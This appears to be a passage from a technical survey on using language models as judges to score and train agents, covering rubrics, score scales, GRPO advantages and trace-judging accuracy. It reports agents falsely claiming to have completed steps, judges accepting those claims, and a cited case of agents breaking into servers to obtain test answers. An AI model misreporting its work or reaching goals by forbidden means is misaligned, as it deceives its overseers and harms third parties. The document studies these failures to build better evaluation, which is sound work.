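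A judge can follow a lenient rule faithfully even if the rule isn't a good one. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o marked an answer CORRECT if any part of it agreed with the right answer. Two of the researchers graded 235 responses by the same criteria. The judge agreed with one on 90.2% of responses and with the other on 86.0%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 95.7%. These figures are evidence that the judge applied the rule much as people would, but not that the rule would be safe to train on, because the researchers were applying it too.

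### How much do principles improve a judge?

Yamauchi and colleagues measured the effect of parts of the template by removing them. They used BIGGEN-Bench, which has criteria written by people, with a description of what earns each score. The table shows how closely each judge's scores tracked human scores.

| Judge | Reference answer in the template? | Correlation with criteria | Correlation without criteria |
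|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.638 | 0.487 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 0.641 | 0.555 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.581 | 0.346 |

The criteria helped in every case, and most when the judge had no reference answer. For GPT-4o, they raised the correlation by 0.075 with a reference answer and by 0.151 without one. For the weaker Llama model, they raised it by 0.086 with one and by 0.235 without. A developer who has no reference answers should therefore put more work into the criteria. The judges date from 2024 and graded single responses, so the size of the effect may differ for a current model that reads an agent's trace.

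GPT-4o scored responses about as consistently without the criteria as with them, though removing them moved its scores further from human scores. Yamauchi and colleagues had it score each response five times and measured how well the five scores agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.908 with the criteria and 0.909 without them.

Different judges may also have different standards. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models graded free-form essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement, on the same kind of scale, fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when the researchers withheld the grading regulation. Without it, GPT-5.4 Pro became more lenient, and the average score it gave rose by 0.87. The regulation seems to have given the models a common standard. It did less for human examiners, who agreed only at 0.36 even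 with all the documents. The models' agreement doesn't prove they were right, because all three could share a mistake.

Principles often take the form of a rubric, which lists criteria and describes what earns each score. Writing a description for every score on every criterion is slow and may be unnecessary. Yamauchi and colleagues found that the model's scores correlated with human scores at least as well when the rubric described only the lowest and highest scores as when it described all five. The scoring template that Zhou and colleagues printed describes only the highest score, so adding a line on what earns the lowest would be an easy improvement.

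Grading the criteria separately also helps. When the judge in *RPC-Bench* scored all of them together, an odd score on one could distort the others, and separate grading reduced this distortion. Separate grading takes longer, however, and often needs one model call per criterion. A checklist goes further and turns each criterion into a yes-or-no question, such as "Do the search results connect this magazine with both founders?"

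### Who should write the principles?

Zhou and colleagues use one fixed set of principles for all tasks. This is convenient, but the "BUST" example in the ticket-sorting template shows that a rule can remain after the reason for it is gone. The alternative is to write principles for each task, as people did for BIGGEN-Bench and GPT-5 did for the about 300 tasks in Gupta and colleagues' work.

Better wording may not correct a judge's bias, however. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges of agents that browse the web, operate computers or control robots. The judges approved too many failed runs, and in the worst cases they detected only half of the failures. This bias persisted across more than 28 templates, including some designed to reduce it, and was worse when the judge had to give only a verdict of success or failure. A checklist should therefore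 cover particular behaviours as well as whether the run succeeded.

One example from Andrade and colleagues is a request to add the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The judge has to decide whether the agent should have sorted the products by price and how opaque the case must be. If it considers these questions while reading the run, it can end up adopting the agent's answers. Andrade and colleagues found judges that wrote elaborate reasons for approving flawed behaviour, even though the same models could describe the right behaviour when asked about it separately.

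One remedy uses two calls to the model. In the first, the model sees the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a good run would look like. In the second, it reads the whole run alongside that description and gives a verdict. The judge therefore writes task-specific principles before it sees a run it might rationalize. Failure detection rose by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. The method depends on the model's knowledge of what success looks like, since a mistaken description would give the second call a mistaken standard.

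Users are another source of principles. Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLibra*, start from remarks that people make after watching an agent, because it is much easier to comment on a run than to design a rubric. They collect one piece of feedback for each run and process it in four stages:

1. GPT-4o splits the feedback into separate points and links each to something the agent did. One user complained that a web agent "did not choose iPhone 14/15", and the model linked this to the step where the agent picked an iPhone 16 Pro from a menu.
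2. Another model, o3-mini, groups similar points into metrics. Each metric has a definition, a list of good behaviours and a list of bad ones. The iPhone complaint went into a metric called "Element Interaction Accuracy".
3. A judge reads each run and rates it +1, −1 or "not applicable" on every metric. The third option matters because a rule about search terms is irrelevant to a run without a search.
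4. A model compares the judge's ratings with the original feedback to check whether the metrics capture what people cared about.

The comparison measures coverage, the share of the users' points that match one of the judge's ratings, and redundancy, the share of positive and negative ratings that match nothing the users mentioned. If users made three points and the judge gave five ratings, two of which matched, coverage would be 2/3 and redundancy 3/5. Zhu and colleagues generate 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics, keep those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and choose the one with the least redundancy.

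Coverage reached 88% on two benchmarks for web agents but only 60% on Sotopia, which consists of social conversations. Coverage was less than 5% lower on feedback that had not been used to create the metrics. People who checked samples of the judge's ratings fully agreed with 92% of them on average. The metrics were often more specific than experts' categories. For example, where experts had recorded that a web agent was "stuck", Zhu and colleagues had separate metrics for recovering from errors, avoiding redundant steps and navigating accurately.

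But users can't report what they don't notice. Experts had attributed 25% of one web agent's failures to misreading the visual page, and no metric captured this problem because the method works from visible behaviour. The preference for low redundancy adds to the difficulty, because people usually made only one or two points about a run, and a rating that matched none of them might still have identified a real fault. A developer would need to add rules by hand for rare but serious faults.

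Zhu and colleagues also used the metrics to improve agents. Two of the researchers rewrote the prompt of an agent that plays the puzzle game Baba Is AI, aiming to raise its ratings and ignoring whether it won. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 52.7% (the paper's text gives 25% and 55%). The feedback came from only 6 of the 40 tasks, so the improvement wasn't limited to tasks with feedback. Because people made the edits, some of the gain may be due to their skill.

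Their experiment with a web agent is closer to a direct test of the principles. They fine-tuned the agent on the 10% of sampled runs with the highest total ratings, and its success rate rose from 34.8% to 39.7% over three rounds. When they selected runs using a judge that rated only whether the agent had reached its goal, the success rate did not improve significantly. The results differed because the two judges selected different runs for the agent to imitate.

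### Choosing few-shot examples

When Zhu and colleagues removed the lists of good and bad behaviour from *AutoLibra* and kept only the definitions, coverage fell by up to 30%, with the largest drop for agents that work alongside a user. An example shows how long is too long, which a definition such as "responds promptly" leaves open.

However, these examples are short descriptions of behaviour, not complete runs with scores. Removing them all at once also doesn't show how many a template needs or how to order them. A developer has to decide these points by reasoning and then test the result.

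Balancing successes and failures is probably the most important part of choosing examples. If every example is a success, the judge has not seen what a failure looks like, and judges already approve too much. Scored examples carry a different risk, because language models are good at continuing patterns. A judge that has read three examples with scores of 7 or 8 may give most runs a 7 or an 8. Zhou and colleagues avoid this because their "BUST" example has no score, but that also gives the judge no indication of how severe to be. The sample question about Hawaii in the *Mem0* template has a gold answer but no agent's reply or verdict, so it shows what kind of answer to expect but not how to grade one.

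Examples can also reveal answers. If a label-free judge's template contains the "BUST" example, the judge has the correct answer to the question about Stoller and Karp, so its accuracy on that question is meaningless. Examples should come from questions outside the training and test sets.

To check whether the judge is copying the examples, the developer can grade the same runs several times, first with the examples in a different order and then with each example's score moved up or down by a point. If the judge's scores change accordingly, it is relying more on the examples than on the runs. A whole trace takes up a lot of space, so a few short example summaries that cover the main types of success and failure are a reasonable start.

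### A label-free template for the magazine agent

According to *MR.PEA*, a paper on improving prompts without labels, the key difficulty is the lack of an explicit signal to guide the changes. In a label-free template, the task description, the trace and the principles have to provide that signal. The template below is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It uses two calls, as Andrade and colleagues recommend, so that the judge commits to a standard before it reads the run. The first call has a short prompt:

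```
An agent will search the web once and then answer this question:
{question}

List the conditions that a correct answer must meet.
Describe the evidence that the search results should contain.
Do not name the answer.
```

The program puts the reply into the "expectations" slot of the main template:

```
You grade runs of an agent that answers factual questions.

TASK
The agent searches the web once and answers from the results.
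The user wants the answer alone, without a sentence around it.

QUESTION
{question}

EXPECTATIONS (you wrote these before you saw the run)
{expectations}

RUN
Search prompt: {search_prompt}
Search query: {search_query}
Search results: {search_results}
Answer prompt: {answer_prompt}
Final answer: {final_answer}

An evaluation template can include rules for the language model that judges the agent's work. For an agent that answers questions by searching, the rules might tell the evaluator to check the final answer against every condition in the question and quote the search result that supports it, or write "unsupported" if there is none. If the evaluator thinks the search results are wrong, it should explain why and advise a better search, without supplying an answer of its own. It should treat a reply that offers several answers as a failure, and ignore how confident or polite the reply sounds.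 It should also name the step that needs to change and give advice that suits other questions too, or write "no change" if nothing needs to change.

SCORES
10: a single answer that meets every condition, is supported by the
    search results and contains no unnecessary words.
0:  no answer, several answers, or an answer that fails a condition
    or is not supported by the search results.

EXAMPLES
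A. The user asked when the Eiffel Tower opened. The search found
   only pages about its height, and the agent replied "1887".
   Comment: Unsupported. Change the search step: the query should
   include the event whose date the user wants.
   Score: 0
B. The user asked for the capital of Australia. The search found a
   page that names Canberra, and the agent replied "Canberra".
   Comment: The page supports the answer. No change.
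   Score: 10
C. The user asked who wrote Frankenstein. The search found a page on
   Mary Shelley, and the agent replied "The author of the novel is
   Mary Shelley."
   Comment: The page supports the answer, but the reply has surplus
   words. Change the answer step: its prompt should ask for the
   answer alone.
   Score: 6

OUTPUT
Comment: your checks, then your advice
Score: a whole number from 0 to 10, on the last line
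```

Rule 3 is meant to stop a judge that misremembers the magazine from writing its mistake into the agent's prompt. The judge can still use what it knows, because a suspicion about the results can lead to a better search. Rule 4 prevents a list of guesses from scoring well under the generous rule. For the wordy "BUST" reply, the judge should find the entry on the magazine in the search results, advise a change to the answer prompt and give a score near 6. It may well copy the score from example C, so the developer should give that example a score that would be acceptable for every wordy but correct reply.

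## What can training do with the score?

The scoring template that Zhou and colleagues printed defines only a score of 10, so a 7 for the wordy "BUST" reply has no fixed meaning. How much this matters depends on how training uses the score. The rollback check in text editing only compares two scores, so it works as long as the better run gets the higher score, but training that updates weights also uses the size of the gap between them.

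### What a 7 means

Two judges can both follow the template and rank three replies in the same order, but space the scores differently. One might give the exact reply a 10, the wordy reply a 6 and "Vogue" a 0, while the other gives them 10, 4 and 0.

Judge scores seem to be more reliable for ranking answers than for measuring how much better one answer is than another. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared three evaluation templates for solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, scored each solution 64 times per template. The templates changed the range of the scores, but the rank correlations between the average scores were all above 0.9, so the solutions stayed in almost the same order. Rankings based on single scores would be less stable, because a single score is noisier than an average of 64.

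The choice of scale also affects the scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and 12 graduate students score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so the short scale was no coarser than the long ones. The models' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, which Zhou and colleagues' template uses. The best scale differed between tasks, and the models included older ones such as GPT-4o, so developers should test a scale on their own task.

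In the same experiment, the panel of models and the panel of students each gave highly reliable average scores on every scale, but the two panels agreed less well with each other. A judge can be consistent and still wrong, for example by giving "Vogue" an 8 every time. Finding this error requires comparing the score with human grades or a label, because repeating the call returns the same score.

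### Group-relative training

Much of the current work on weight training with a judge uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares a group of attempts at the same task, often eight. A program converts each attempt's score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the wording of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The change is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

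*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of eight responses, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The mean score is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.263.

| Score | Number of runs | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | +0.125 | +0.47 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.075 | −0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.675 | −2.56 |

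Six of the eight runs have the same score, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The scores don't show which of those six runs is best, and most of the training signal pushes the agent away from whatever the failed run did. A run's advantage also depends on the other runs' scores. Without the failed run, the run that scored 0.6 would have an advantage of −2.45 instead of −0.28, although its own score would be the same.

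Because the middle of the scale is undefined, the judge's choice between two middle scores can reverse the direction of training. In a group of three replies where "BUST" scores 10 and "Vogue" scores 0, a score of 6 gives the wordy reply an advantage of +0.16, so training encourages it. A score of 4 gives it an advantage of −0.16, so training discourages it.

A generally lenient or severe judge does no harm here, because adding two points to every score, or doubling every score, leaves the advantages unchanged. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Seven scores of 10 and one of 9 produce the same advantages as seven scores of 10 and one of 0, with +0.38 for each of the seven and −2.65 for the other. If the 9 was a random scoring error, training strongly discourages a good run. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) tests alongside the standard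 method, leaves out the division. Small but systematic preferences can also affect training. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces how a hidden trait that accounts for only 0.4–4% of a judge's effect can still change the trained model.

Because the formula compares runs of the same task, a judge's overall agreement with human grades can be misleading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score, from 0 to 100, four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 within a prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts getting worse responses than others, a difference that subtracting the group mean removes. When the judge picked the best of the four responses, it achieved 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over a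 random choice. Landesberg did not train a model on these scores, but GRPO depends on the same comparisons within a prompt.

### When every run gets the same score

If all eight runs score 8, the mean is also 8, so each run's distance from the mean is zero, and so is its advantage. The model learns nothing from a group of runs that all get the same score, whether they were all excellent or all terrible.

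Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove a related result for a judge whose score is only part of the reward. They train a planner, a model that writes reasoning for a second, fixed model to use. Half of the reward depends on whether the second model's answer passes a test. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate. Let *q* be the success rate with the reasoning, *q*₀ the rate without it, and *c* a quality score that is the same for every run. The expected reward is then

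0.5*q* + 0.5*c*(*q* − *q*₀) = 0.5(1 + *c*)*q* − 0.5*cq*₀

The last term is the same for every run of a task, so subtracting the mean removes it. The factor 0.5(1 + *c*) is also the same for every run, so only *q* determines their order. The model can still learn from the test results, but the judge adds no information about which reasoning is better.

Han and colleagues' experiment came close to this case. A prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples of reasoning. With this judge in the reward, the planner and the second model together averaged 51.5% on four coding benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for training on test results alone. A scorer trained on sound and deliberately damaged reasoning for the same problems raised the average to 54.9%. The prompted judge added nothing useful, though the drop of less than a point may be chance.

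Other judges also cluster their scores near the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Qwen3-235B-A22B gave most solutions a score near 10, while the GPT-OSS judges used a broad part of the 1–10 scale. *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that showing the judge several candidates together reduces the problem. Depending on the dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of translations when it scored them one at a time, and to between 22% and 40% when it scored them as a group. In training, the rewards from one-at-a-time scoring soon came close to their maximum and left little to learn from.

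### Forms a score can take

**Pass or fail.** With only two scores, the judge doesn't have to decide how far apart replies should be. But the wordy reply then gets the same score as either "BUST" or "Vogue", wherever the developer draws the line. Each run with the rarer verdict also gets more weight. If one run in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. A group in which every run passes or every run fails gives no signal.

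A short scale can have a description for every point. For the magazine agent, 3 could mean the name alone, 2 the name with extra words, 1 the name among several guesses, and 0 a wrong answer. A 2 then has the same meaning for any judge that follows the descriptions. But the equal steps between scores are still the developer's choice, and they may not match how serious the faults are, since extra words may be a much smaller fault than a list of guesses.

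A scale of 0 to 100 offers 101 values, but judges don't use most of them. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 used only about 20 values, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied.

The score can be a weighted sum of checklist items. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds the weights of the criteria met and divides by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose naming the right magazine has a weight of 6, support from the search results has a weight of 2, and surplus words have a weight of −2. The wordy reply scores (6 + 2 − 2)/8 = 0.75, and "BUST" scores (6 + 2)/8 = 1. The total distinguishes more cases than a single pass or fail, and the gaps between scores depend on weights that people can inspect and change. With poorly chosen weights, meeting several minor criteria can still outweigh getting the answer wrong.

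The judge can **rank runs** by comparing them directly, without giving any absolute score. *ArenaRL* (2026) describes one format in which the judge compares every run with every other run, and a run's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Eight runs require 28 comparisons, and the number grows roughly with the square of the group's size. *ArenaFlow* (2026) instead uses a knockout tournament, which needs far fewer comparisons and is seeded by comparing runs with a reference run.

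A judge that compares two responses directly can find differences it misses when scoring each one separately. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses and found that direct comparison reduced the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. The judge's choices then captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over chance, up from 21.1%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. However, the 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones in which one response was deliberately bad. The gains were also less reliable when the judge had to choose among four responses on a limited budget. A rollback check involves only two runs, so direct comparison is an obvious alternative to scoring them separately.

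However, a ranking doesn't show how much better one run is than another. *ArenaFlow* gives the best run a reward of 1, the worst a reward of 0 and the others evenly spaced rewards in between. In a group of eight, the advantages therefore always run from +1.53 to −1.53. Eight nearly identical runs produce as strong a training signal as eight very different ones, even though their ranking may be mostly noise.

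Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. G-Eval (2023) uses these probabilities to compute a weighted average of the possible scores. If a judge gives 60% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 10% to a 6, the result is 7.2. Two outputs rarely get the same average. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it may add little if the judge's written reasoning already leads to one number.

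*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the steps of a mathematical solution. The judge reads each step and assigns probabilities to "+" for correct and "−" for incorrect. Suppose the probabilities of "+" for three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The plausibility that the first error is in step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, and the plausibility that there is no error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. The method uses the logarithms of these products as scores.

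Gadetsky and colleagues then score several solutions in one prompt, so that the judge reads the earlier solutions and their proposed labels as examples. However, the joint score can be very high when every solution has the same label, wherever the errors really are, because the model continues the pattern. This happened with two labels, "error in the first step" and "no errors". To prevent it, they add a penalty when these two labels cover more than about 75% of a batch.

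With this correction, they used no labels to train a separate model to find the first error. On all four parts of a standard test, it did better than the same base model judging each solution alone. On the olympiad problems, the F1 score, which here combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, rose from 29.4 to 42.7. The experiment combined the joint score with training, so the gain does not come from reading probabilities alone.

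### Do more accurate judges train better models?

Zhang and colleagues tested this in September 2026. They used GRPO, with eight responses per question, to train two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own weighted checklist, and the judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models on two tests in each field. With two trained models, two judges and four tests, each comparison of judging methods had 16 results. The study used single responses rather than agents' traces.

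The standard judge considered one criterion at a time, wrote a critique and then gave a verdict of true or false. Zhang and colleagues changed one feature at a time:

- the verdict became a rating from 0 to 10
- the critique came after the verdict, or the judge wrote none
- the judge considered all the criteria in a single call

They measured how often responses to the same question tied and how often all eight responses received the same reward. To measure accuracy, they compared the judge's verdicts with the consensus of three stronger models. They also checked whether each critique supported its verdict, whether the verdict stayed the same over five repeated calls, and whether it changed when the instructions were stricter or more permissive.

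| Change from the standard judge | Ties | Accuracy | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Fewer in 8 of 8 settings | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with the small judge, lower in 4 of 4 with the strong one | Higher in 10 of 16 |
| Critique after the verdict | No consistent change | Best of the three critique options in 5 of 8 settings | Higher in 12 of 16, equal in 2 |
| All criteria in one call | More in 7 of 8 settings | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Lower in 10 of 16 |

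The ratings are the main evidence that a more accurate score isn't always more useful for training. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in every setting, but training on them produced better models in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller judge, ratings were usually more accurate but led to better models in only three of eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings to finer distinctions between responses, which give GRPO more groups to learn from.

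But the accuracy figures for the two formats are not directly comparable. A rating one point away from the consensus counts as 90% correct, while a true-or-false verdict gets full credit or none. The same partial credit makes ratings look more stable over repeated calls. In the other two comparisons, where every verdict was true or false, the more accurate method also tended to train better models. The study therefore supports the claim that accuracy is an incomplete guide, but not that it is unimportant.

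Tie rates also don't fully predict the results of training. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing critiques, 69% of pairs tied and 39% of groups had identical rewards. When it wrote a critique before each verdict, those figures were 35% and 6%. Yet the two trained models scored almost the same on both medical tests, at 0.262 and 0.323 without critiques and 0.261 and 0.321 with them.

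Yamauchi and colleagues found that putting comments first helped GPT-4o when it had no criteria or reference answer. But in the critique experiment the judges had criteria, and the small judge did better when it gave the verdict first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. A developer with a small judge should therefore test both orders.

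Judging all the criteria together takes fewer calls, but it made the small judge more lenient, especially on criteria early and in the middle of the list. The small judge's ties on Qwen3-1.7B's science answers rose from 26% to 64%. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less, so using fewer calls may be worthwhile with a strong judge.

Many of the differences between trained models were no larger than the variation between repeated training runs. GPT-OSS-120B both helped set the consensus labels and graded the final models, and its preferences may resemble those of GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from the same family. A further test with a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results for ratings and critique order, each of which won three of four comparisons. It showed no advantage for separate calls.

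The scores were also useful without any training. Zhang and colleagues had an unchanged model write several answers and used a judge's score from 0 to 100 to pick the best. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with 40. This result is more favourable than Landesberg's, perhaps because the judge had a checklist for each question, which the final grader also used.

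### Noise in the rollback check

Random variation misleads the rollback check more often when the judge's scores are noisier. Suppose an edit lowers the true average score by one point, and the judge's scores vary around each version's true average with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores, one from each version, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The noise in this difference outweighs the one-point loss about 24% of the time, and the harmful edit survives.

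Averaging *n* scores on each side reduces the standard deviation of the difference to √(2/*n*). With nine scores on each side, it is 0.47, and the harmful edit is kept about 2% of the time.

| True effect of the edit | Chance of keeping it with one score per side | Chance of keeping it with nine scores per side |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 2 points | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| Loses 1 point | 24% | 2% |
| No effect | 50% | 50% |
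| Gains 1 point | 76% | 98% |

Whole-number scores make the single comparison worse, because Zhou and colleagues' rule keeps an edit when the scores tie. If the true averages are 7 and 6 and the judge rounds each noisy score to a whole number, the rule keeps the harmful edit about 36% of the time. Requiring a clear improvement would remove this bias but would also reject more good edits.

The independence assumption can also fail. If the judge misreads the task in the same way every time, averaging its scores reduces the noise but doesn't remove the error. If the system edits the agent only after a low score, some of those scores will be low by chance, so the next run will tend to score higher even if the edit does nothing.

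Repeating trials more times may not improve training much. Han and colleagues estimated how much a piece of reasoning helped by running one, three or five trials with it and the same number without it. The trained systems averaged 53.8%, 54.9% and 53.2% respectively on the coding benchmarks. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over five trials removed useful contrasts, but averaging more trials doesn't change the true difference, so the drop may be chance variation between training runs.

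Scoring the same run nine times averages out noise from the judge but not from the agent, which may do well on one attempt and badly on the next. If each source accounts for half of the variance, scoring one run of each version nine times reduces the harmful edit's survival rate only from 24% to 17%. Reaching 2% requires nine separate runs of each version, each scored once.

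## Can a judge score a whole execution trace reliably?

In recent tests, the best judges correctly classified about nine in ten traces as successes or failures. They are much less reliable at finding the step where a run went wrong, which is the most important information for text editing.

### What a trace shows that an answer doesn't

Suppose the magazine agent replies "BUST", but its search found only pages about gardening. The answer is correct, so a judge given only the answer gives it full marks. The trace shows that the name must have come from the model's memory, and the same search step may fail on the next question.

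An agent can also succeed because of what an earlier run left behind. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) trains phone agents on tasks such as turning on the dark theme. Between runs, the system returns the phone to its home screen but leaves other changes in place, and it fully resets the phone only occasionally. If the dark theme is already on, an agent that does nothing ends in the required state, and only the trace shows that it never opened the settings.

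Some agents reach the goal by forbidden means, and a check of their answers alone would reward them for it. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a security incident at OpenAI as evidence that strong agents can break into other organisations' servers to get the answers to a test.

In other runs, the agent skips a requirement. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped. The trace contains no purchase, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought the cereal.

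Finally, a trace shows how far a run got before it failed. If the task is to produce a document, an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both leave no document and score zero. A judge that reads the traces can score the two runs differently, so GRPO may still get a training signal from a group of eight failed runs.

### Why traces are hard to judge

Traces can be very long. In *OSWorld-Pro*, where agents operate a desktop computer, the judge reads an average of about 145,000 tokens per task, sometimes including hundreds of screenshots. The whole trace goes into one request of up to 500 megabytes, a size only OpenAI's models accepted. Judging 305 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting cost about $250, or 82 cents each. This is much cheaper than a human annotator, who needed 5 to 20 hours per task, but expensive for a training run with tens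 of thousands of traces. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 5 cents per task and was only three percentage points less accurate at judging whether the agent had completed each subgoal.

Much of a trace is irrelevant to the verdict, and extra information can make a judge worse. Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the final web page as a screenshot, a text outline of the page's elements, or both. Of the runs it approved, 64.5% were real successes with the screenshot alone and 62.1% with both, a small difference.

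A trace also usually contains the agent's own account of what it did, and a persuasive account can sway a judge. In one example from Lù and colleagues, a user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the one the user had described. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another example, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim.

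Leaving out the agent's reasoning may reduce a judge's accuracy only slightly. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges that saw three screenshots per run, with and without the agent's reasoning. Including the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% and left Qwen2.5-VL-72B's unchanged at 84.0%. A developer who worries that the agent's reasoning might mislead the judge could therefore provide only the actions and what the environment returned.

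### How accurate are the verdicts?

The two most common measures are precision, the share of approved runs that succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that the judge approved. False positives lower precision and false negatives lower recall. The F1 score combines the two measures.

In 2025, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 traces from four web agents and had experts label each for success, side effects and unnecessary repetition. None of the 12 judges they tested reached 70% precision. The best, GPT-4o, had a recall of 83.1% and a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it approved were failures. Most of the agents failed more often than they succeeded, which made precision lower than it would be on a balanced set of traces.

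The judges were even worse at spotting side effects, such as buying products the user hadn't asked for. When GPT-4o mini flagged a side effect, it was right about 7% of the time, even though the evidence was in the trace. Training on these flags would mostly have penalized runs that had no side effects.

The benchmarks' own hand-written rules made the opposite mistake, recognising only 55.9% of the successes, though their precision was 83.8%. As with the wordy "BUST" reply, one rule rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because the rule accepted only the park's name.

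In 2026, Wang, Gu and colleagues built MobileJudgeBench from 931 traces of four phone agents in 59 apps. Two to four people labelled each trace and settled disagreements by discussion, and 53% of the runs were successes. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models, and the 30 resulting judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of the traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion, so the best judges agreed with the final labels about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

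The most accurate judge used the simplest method, which gave the model the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. This method was right on 90.9% of traces with Gemini 3 Flash and 90.8% with GPT-5-mini. A more elaborate method reached 90.6% with GPT-5-mini but used six times as many tokens. Among the four strongest methods, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method explained 11%.

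The kind of mistake depended on the model. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at traces that at least four of the five more elaborate methods got wrong. GPT-5-mini had 48 such traces, of which 30 were false negatives, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 78, of which 71 were false positives. So the over-approval that Andrade and colleagues found is common but not universal, and developers have to measure it for the judge they use.

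Most of Qwen's false positives came from missing a constraint (27 cases), such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot, or from accepting half-finished work (27 cases). Another 17 were surface matches, where the screen looked like success and the judge didn't check the details. For the magazine question, a page of women's magazines would look right whichever one the agent named. Surface matches were the most common cause of GPT-5-mini's false positives, with eight cases. Its false negatives often came from relying too much on the last screenshot and missing that the agent had completed the task earlier.

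Beechey and colleagues tested how much of a run a judge should see. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 296 human-labelled traces of phone agents, 147 in English and 149 in Chinese. The table shows F1 scores for some of their prompts.

| What the judge sees | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The final state only | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| All screenshots and actions | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| The same, with marks where the agent tapped | 0.91 | 0.83 |
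| The same, with marks and summaries of what changed | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| The same, with marks, summaries and guesses at the agent's purpose | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The full history improved F1 by 0.09 in English and 0.12 in Chinese. The additions had smaller and less consistent effects. Summaries cancelled the benefit of the marks in English but gave the best result in Chinese. The headline scores of 0.91 and 0.85 are probably a little high, because Beechey and colleagues picked the best of eight full-history prompts for each language using the same traces they reported its score on. In English, the marks raised accuracy from 85% to 90%, a difference of about seven traces.

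Wang, Gu and colleagues also found that showing the judge earlier screenshots helped. Their simple judge, using GPT-5-mini, was 83.8% accurate with only the last screenshot and 90.8% accurate with up to 48. Accuracy fell to 86.7% with 192 screenshots, each shrunk to keep the total number of pixels the same.

**Agents that use tools.** In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using agent with a judge that gives three separate verdicts: whether the answer completes everything the user asked for (quality), whether the tool results support the answer's claims (faithfulness), and whether those results contain enough evidence for the task (utility). On 100 human-labelled traces, the judge agreed with the human labels 89% of the time on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility.

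A sample of 100 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* is

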